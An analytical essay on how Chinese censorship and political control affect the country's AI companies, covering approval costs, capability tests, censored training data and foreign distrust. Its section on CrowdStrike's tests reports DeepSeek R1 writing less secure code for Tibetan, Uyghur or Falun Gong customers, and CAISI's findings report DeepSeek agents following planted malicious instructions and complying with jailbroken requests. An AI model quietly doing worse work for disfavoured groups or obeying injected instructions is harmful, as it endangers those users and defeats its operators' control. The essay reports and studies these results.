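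These purchases came after DeepSeek had built its best-known model, so they cannot explain its success. They may not fund its next model either. The firms studied in *AI-tocracy* won contracts for software they made themselves, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights for free, and the military contracts went to defence companies that build tools on top of them. The state can therefore rely heavily on DeepSeek without paying it much.

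Official policy does not direct this money to particular developers. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC issued for government offices, do not recommend any model or supplier.

Censorship also creates a market for AI tools that screen users' posts. Ryan and colleagues found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell these tools to smaller companies. The sales give the big companies revenue and a reason to improve software that understands text and images. But the money comes mostly from other Chinese companies that would otherwise need less of this software. For the industry as a whole, the sales largely move money from small firms to large ones, unless the tools are also good at catching fraud and spam or sell well abroad.

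The state's influence on technology is clearest in minority languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor what people write in them, and companies have little commercial reason to improve them. The state is therefore supporting models for these languages, and its stated aim is to monitor and control communication. Political control produces new language technology here, but few customers other than the state would pay for it.

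Government data probably matters even less to chatbot companies than government purchases do. Street video does not teach a model to write an essay or fix a program. Cheng and Lim note that DeepSeek trained its models on public web pages and public data sets, and coding tools learn largely from public code. Police files might help a model that summarises cases for prosecutors, but they would be of little use in training a general chatbot. Political control may even make data worse. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) discusses research by Eddie Yang, who argues that repression can remove examples of dissent from public text.

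Chinese language-model companies may get a different kind of data advantage from industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says that cheap open models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, which generates real-world data. That advantage would come from China's manufacturing base and open-weight models rather than from surveillance.

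The facial recognition boom may have helped language models indirectly, through people who moved between the two fields. Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax in 2021, had been an executive at the facial recognition company SenseTime. SenseTime turned to generative AI in 2023, though Cheng and Lim see little technological continuity with its earlier work. One founder's career does not show how much the boom contributed, and skilled engineers might have gone into AI without it.

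Protection from foreign competition is the most likely way that political control has helped China's chatbot companies. The content rules help keep foreign chatbots out, and the authorities have also been discouraging the use of foreign models on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. This leaves Chinese companies with most of the country's users.

The Chinese state keeps American chatbots out, but American companies also withhold them. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it cut off developers there who had been using its models. Anthropic does not serve the country either. Chinese companies might still face little American competition at home if Beijing dropped its content rules, so only part of their protection comes from political control.

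The protected market is also fiercely competitive. When DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. Chinese companies have users at home but not the high profits that protection often brings. Protection also cannot explain why customers abroad choose Chinese models when American ones are available. TechRadar reports that American companies have been turning to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's because of their lower prices and their quality.

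## What content control costs China's AI firms

Content control delays some chatbot launches in China, makes Chinese models unreliable on ordinary tasks that involve politics, and gives foreign customers another reason for distrust. There is little evidence that it makes the models generally worse at mathematics, science or programming. It may harm censorship most, because software trained on censored text has trouble recognising dissent.

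### Getting approved

Even a small company can meet the national standard's minimum of 3,000 test questions, which would take 250 hours to write at five minutes each. Many companies do far more. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that applicants were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. At the same pace, that would take one person between one and a little over three years. This is a negligible amount of work for Alibaba and 1 to 3 percent of a year's work for a start-up with 100 employees. Language models can now draft many of the questions.

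Delay probably hurts companies more than the compliance work does. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed its first review without being told clearly why. It asked other companies what they had done, adjusted its model and passed the second time. The whole process took months. The best Chinese models trail the leaders by only a few months, so a product can be out of date by the time it launches. But a company can keep training while it waits, and it can serve customers abroad without filing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the stronger K3.1 Pro before December, so the filing system has not kept it from releasing models quickly.

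Fixed costs like these should fall harder on small firms. Tencent and ByteDance already had moderators, keyword lists, lawyers and contacts at the CAC. But the first group of companies the government allowed to open chatbots to the public, on 31 August 2023, included the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax, while Alibaba and Tencent had to wait until September. Those start-ups had plenty of money and good connections, so their success is weak evidence of how a company of ten people would fare.

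A company that small will probably build its app on a model that someone else has filed, and doing so requires only registration. This is cheap, but it steers small firms towards renting models from larger ones. Content control may therefore affect the number of companies that try to train their own models more than the number of AI apps in China.

The political risk is harder to quantify. In February 2023 a small company called Yuanyu launched ChatYuan, one of China's first chatbots. It went offline within days, after users shared its answers, including one that called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression. In October 2023 a parent found an essay critical of Mao Zedong on a study tablet made by iFlytek. The company's shares fell 10 percent in a day, the most the exchange allows, which wiped out about 12 billion yuan in market value. That is 1,200 times the largest fine in the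 amended Cybersecurity Law. iFlytek blamed a third party for the text, which its own AI had not written. Many start-ups, unlike iFlytek, could not survive such a loss.

### Whether censorship weakens other skills

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a good test of whether political training damages a model's general ability, because it gives strongly pro-government answers even in English. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, nevertheless found in April 2026 that it was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models.

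| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Advanced science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

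The gaps are largest in puzzles, hacking and long programming tasks, which have little to do with Chinese politics. Deleting accounts of 1989 seems unlikely to make a model worse at rearranging coloured grids. Other explanations fit the pattern better. DeepSeek did well on public tests, which developers can train for, and worse on CAISI's private tests.

Two experiments on DeepSeek's R1 come closer to isolating the effect of censorship, because each began with the same model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained R1 on about 40,000 prompts to remove its political refusals and found that its mathematics and reasoning scores stayed about the same. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University trained R1 to avoid politically sensitive content more reliably and reported that general performance fell by less than 1 percent. Both teams had an interest in reporting little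 damage, but they changed the censorship in opposite directions and both found little change in the other abilities they tested.

Standard tests almost never mention Chinese politics, though, so they would miss damage to real work that involves it. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (Truex), Jennifer Pan, the Stanford political scientist who measured refusals with Xu, describes asking DeepSeek about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall while planning a trip to China for relatives. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the app erased the whole conversation, including ticket prices and opening times. When Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has asked DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it has refused or got them wrong.

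These are anecdotes, and Pan says that no one knows how common such failures are. The app's filter probably caused the first one, and if so, a foreign company running the downloaded model would never see it. The same applies to Kimi's refusals to answer questions about a state-owned distiller, which it gave on Moonshot's own service but not elsewhere. A lawyer or financial analyst in China can't avoid the filters this way, and Chinese official documents are full of the names that trigger them.

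### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

The best evidence that spillover can also come from a model's weights is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full R1 model on its own machines, so no filter from DeepSeek's app could interfere. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with an instruction that described the customer. The tasks stayed the same while the customer changed, for example from "a financial institution" to "a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model then scored each program for security, and its verdicts matched a human's in 91 percent of a sample of 85.

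R1's programs had serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also made the code significantly worse. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group without a login check, so anyone could open the page that managed users' accounts. A website it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

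CrowdStrike describes the increase as "up to 50%", which sounds larger than it is. In the Tibet test, 68 of 250 programs had serious flaws, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the ordinary rate. With 121 versions of the instruction, about six would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the words had no effect, and CrowdStrike does not report correcting for this. It also doesn't report whether the AI judge could see the customer's name. However, it is unlikely that the affected topics would be Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong by chance alone.

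The refusals are more convincing evidence. R1 declined 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the group was sensitive but that it would focus on the technical question. It then drew up a detailed plan and still refused to write the code.

CrowdStrike suggests that political training led DeepSeek's model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this made its code worse as a side effect. It does not think that DeepSeek taught the model to sabotage anyone. Other researchers have found a similar side effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

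Earlier results from the same company support this explanation. The *Washington Post* published them in September 2025, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists them as a case of indirect harm from biased AI. In those tests, R1 wrote flawed code for industrial control systems 22.8 percent of the time, and 42.1 percent of the time when the Islamic State was to run them. The model apparently does worse work for any customer its training has linked to danger. Most developers would want a model to treat the Islamic State with caution, but Chinese political training may have put Uyghurs and Tibetans in the same category.

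Comparing two Chinese models would be a fairly simple way to check whether political training causes the flaws. Frank's tests found no special censorship of Chinese subjects in MiniMax's model and a great deal in Alibaba's. If political training is the cause, MiniMax's model should write nearly the same code when a customer is Tibetan, and Alibaba's should write clearly worse code. CrowdStrike published figures for only one full-size Chinese model.

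### The authoritarian data problem

Censorship software learns from posts labelled acceptable or forbidden, looking for patterns that separate the two. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression undermines this process because people who fear punishment stop writing forbidden things, so the software sees few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in the abstract of a draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) and Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* later call it the "authoritarian data problem".

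Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz had argued earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), that China had largely escaped the dilemma. By removing posts selectively, they thought, the state could stop people from organising and still use the internet to learn what people thought. Yang's answer, in effect, is that people also censor themselves, and officials cannot choose to leave up posts that were never made.

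Yang tested the argument on 10 million posts from Weibo. According to Crooked Timber, Yang obtained the model that a Chinese social media company uses to score posts for political sensitivity, and so could approximate real censorship software. The software censored less accurately when more repression had preceded it. It was least accurate in political crises, when people suddenly write what they had been keeping to themselves, in words that are rare in its training data. Law gives the example of people who protested against the zero-COVID policy by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a keyword list to match.

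Collecting more posts hardly improved the software, and a hypothetical example may help explain why. Suppose that 1,000 of every million posts would openly call for a protest if nobody were afraid, and that fear cuts this to 50. If fear only made such posts rarer, a company could collect 20 million posts to get 1,000 examples. But the people who still dare to post choose safer words, so the company gets 1,000 hints and puns and still lacks the blunt language that appears when people stop being afraid.

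Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who can write freely. Free speech abroad can therefore make censorship in China more precise, which Yang (2024) calls ironic in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*. Law is more skeptical because Chinese users have slang and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign sites. Law also says that simulations of this remedy have not made up for the missing data. Both could be right, since foreign posts may close only part of the gap.

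I would put less weight on this experiment for the software of 2026 than for the software it tested.

The draft dates from 2023, before Chinese companies had strong language models. Those models were trained on a great deal of foreign text and contain information about what happened in 1989. Most of those that Liu and colleagues tested could tell criticism from organising, but the test requests were written in clear English, and a pun on Weibo is much harder to classify.

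Censorship software can also be useful without being accurate. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, studied a system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but it was good at sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. Speakers at an event held by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, thought that the Party deliberately lets some material through when that suits the state, while steadily closing the gaps that matter.

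The problem doesn't affect every tool of control, either. Roberts and Truex discussed whether a shortage of dissidents might also weaken surveillance. Such a shortage probably does little harm to facial recognition, since cameras record people's faces whether or not they censor themselves, and the economists' studies of police contracts found that having more cameras was associated with more software.

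Censors can make filtering software stricter so that it misses fewer forbidden posts, but it then removes more harmless ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this a calibration dilemma. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are forbidden. A strict filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will remove 950 forbidden posts and 9,990 harmless ones. A looser filter might wrongly flag only 999 harmless posts but let 300 forbidden ones through. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers swing between strict and loose filtering, and that China is an example.

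The state bears the risk of a missed protest. When harmless posts are removed, the platforms lose those posts and the users who wrote them. The platforms also pay human reviewers to check doubtful cases. Law considers it unclear whether AI has made public security any cheaper overall. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than the official military budget, though only a small part of this spending would have gone to censorship.

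Censored text also affects what ordinary language software learns, to the detriment of its users. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The programs learned which words tend to occur in similar contexts. Their associations for democracy, freedom, collective action and figures from Chinese history were very different, and those differences persisted in applications built on them. Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so a developer who wants a lot of Chinese text will collect far more of the censored kind. This makes a model less reliable on Chinese politics but gives no reason to expect it to do worse on physics.

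### Foreign customers

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of it becoming famous in January 2025. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. The main concern was where users' data went and who could demand to see it. That concern comes from the Chinese state's power over Chinese companies, and would remain even if DeepSeek answered every question about Tiananmen. The restrictions also mostly applied to the app, and a company can download the model's weights and run them on its own servers without sending data to China.

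US government evaluations criticize Chinese models for weak security as well as censorship. In September 2025 CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow planted malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Of the Chinese models CAISI had tested, it was also the most censored. A developer can evidently train a model to follow the Party's limits on speech without making it secure against misuse.

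In the press release, the US commerce secretary said American AI "dominates", so the release was partly a sales pitch. CAISI has since published findings favorable to Chinese firms. In 2025 it said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

Security has become the larger worry as Chinese models have improved. In July 2026 the American centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covered only hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Two months later an American developer reported that a newer Z.ai model could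 build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Chinese companies could reduce some of the distrust themselves. A former State Department official who led American AI diplomacy complains in Just Security that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, publish neither rigorous evaluations nor extensive documentation. The official also blames Washington, because CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but the results then stalled inside the government.

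The strongest political attack came on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen compared these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They accused Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting the models' outputs through fraudulent accounts, and warned that businesses would depend on suppliers who answer to Beijing. Their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

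The same investigation found that many American companies had not been put off. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of worldwide downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to July 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may use a single copy for millions of customers.

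Political control matters little to Airbnb's use of Qwen, because a chatbot that answers questions about check-in times rarely has to discuss politically sensitive topics such as Taiwan. Some Chinese models also censor less in the languages foreign customers use. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Distrust may reduce Chinese developers' revenue more than their number of users. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. They run the models in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China but also means that Alibaba earns nothing from them. Customers who trusted Alibaba might have paid for its service, but some would have run the free version anyway to save money or customise it, so the lost income is hard to estimate.

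That loss could grow. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Once a Chinese developer charges for a model, an American buyer has to decide whether to sign a contract with it, and a ban on federal work would matter more to that decision. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the scrutiny political and say it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right about costs, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models would take six months.

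Customers might also question the politics of models made outside China. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. A customer who dislikes Grok's politics can choose another American model, but every public chatbot in China has to follow the same political rules.

### Chips, money and people

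People who think the harm from censorship is overstated usually point to limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder named the American chip ban as his main problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Lin said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. In tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro lags furthest in skills that developers improve with a great deal of experimental training, which fits this account.

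But Chinese executives can complain publicly about Washington and not about the Party, so they would blame a lack of chips even if censorship were a serious burden. This makes their statements weaker evidence than they seem. Figures for computing power are better evidence because they don't depend on what executives are free to say, and they show a very large American lead.

Censorship does not appear to have shrunk China's pool of AI talent either. By MacroPolo's count, the share of the world's top AI researchers who work in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the CAC was extending its rules to algorithms. Some researchers may have left because of politics, but too few to reverse the trend.

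The campaign against internet companies helped drive private investors away, so political control in the broad sense reduced the money available to AI firms. But the rules on what a chatbot may say are only a small part of that control. Investors who remember what happened to Ant may worry far more about the Party's power over companies than about the cost of a test-question bank.

Researchers could separate these causes better than they have so far by comparing similar firms before and after a change, as the economists who studied police contracts did. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 for public chatbots, but companies that served only foreign customers or sold AI to factories were exempt. If content control slows companies down, the regulated companies should have fallen behind the exempt ones after that date in hiring, investment or the pace of new releases. Chip shortages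 ought to affect both groups. The H20 ban of 2025 offers a similar test of the effect of chips, because the content rules hardly changed while it lasted. During the ban, companies without large stocks of chips should have fallen behind those that had them.

The clearest test of how distrust affects foreign sales would compare paid use of a Chinese model with that of an equally good American or European one at the same price, now that Amazon and Mistral also publish weights. Any remaining gap would be a fair measure of distrust, but finding out how much of that distrust comes from censorship would require asking buyers.

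The CAC could settle the question of compliance costs from its own records, which should show how many companies applied, how long each waited and how many gave up.
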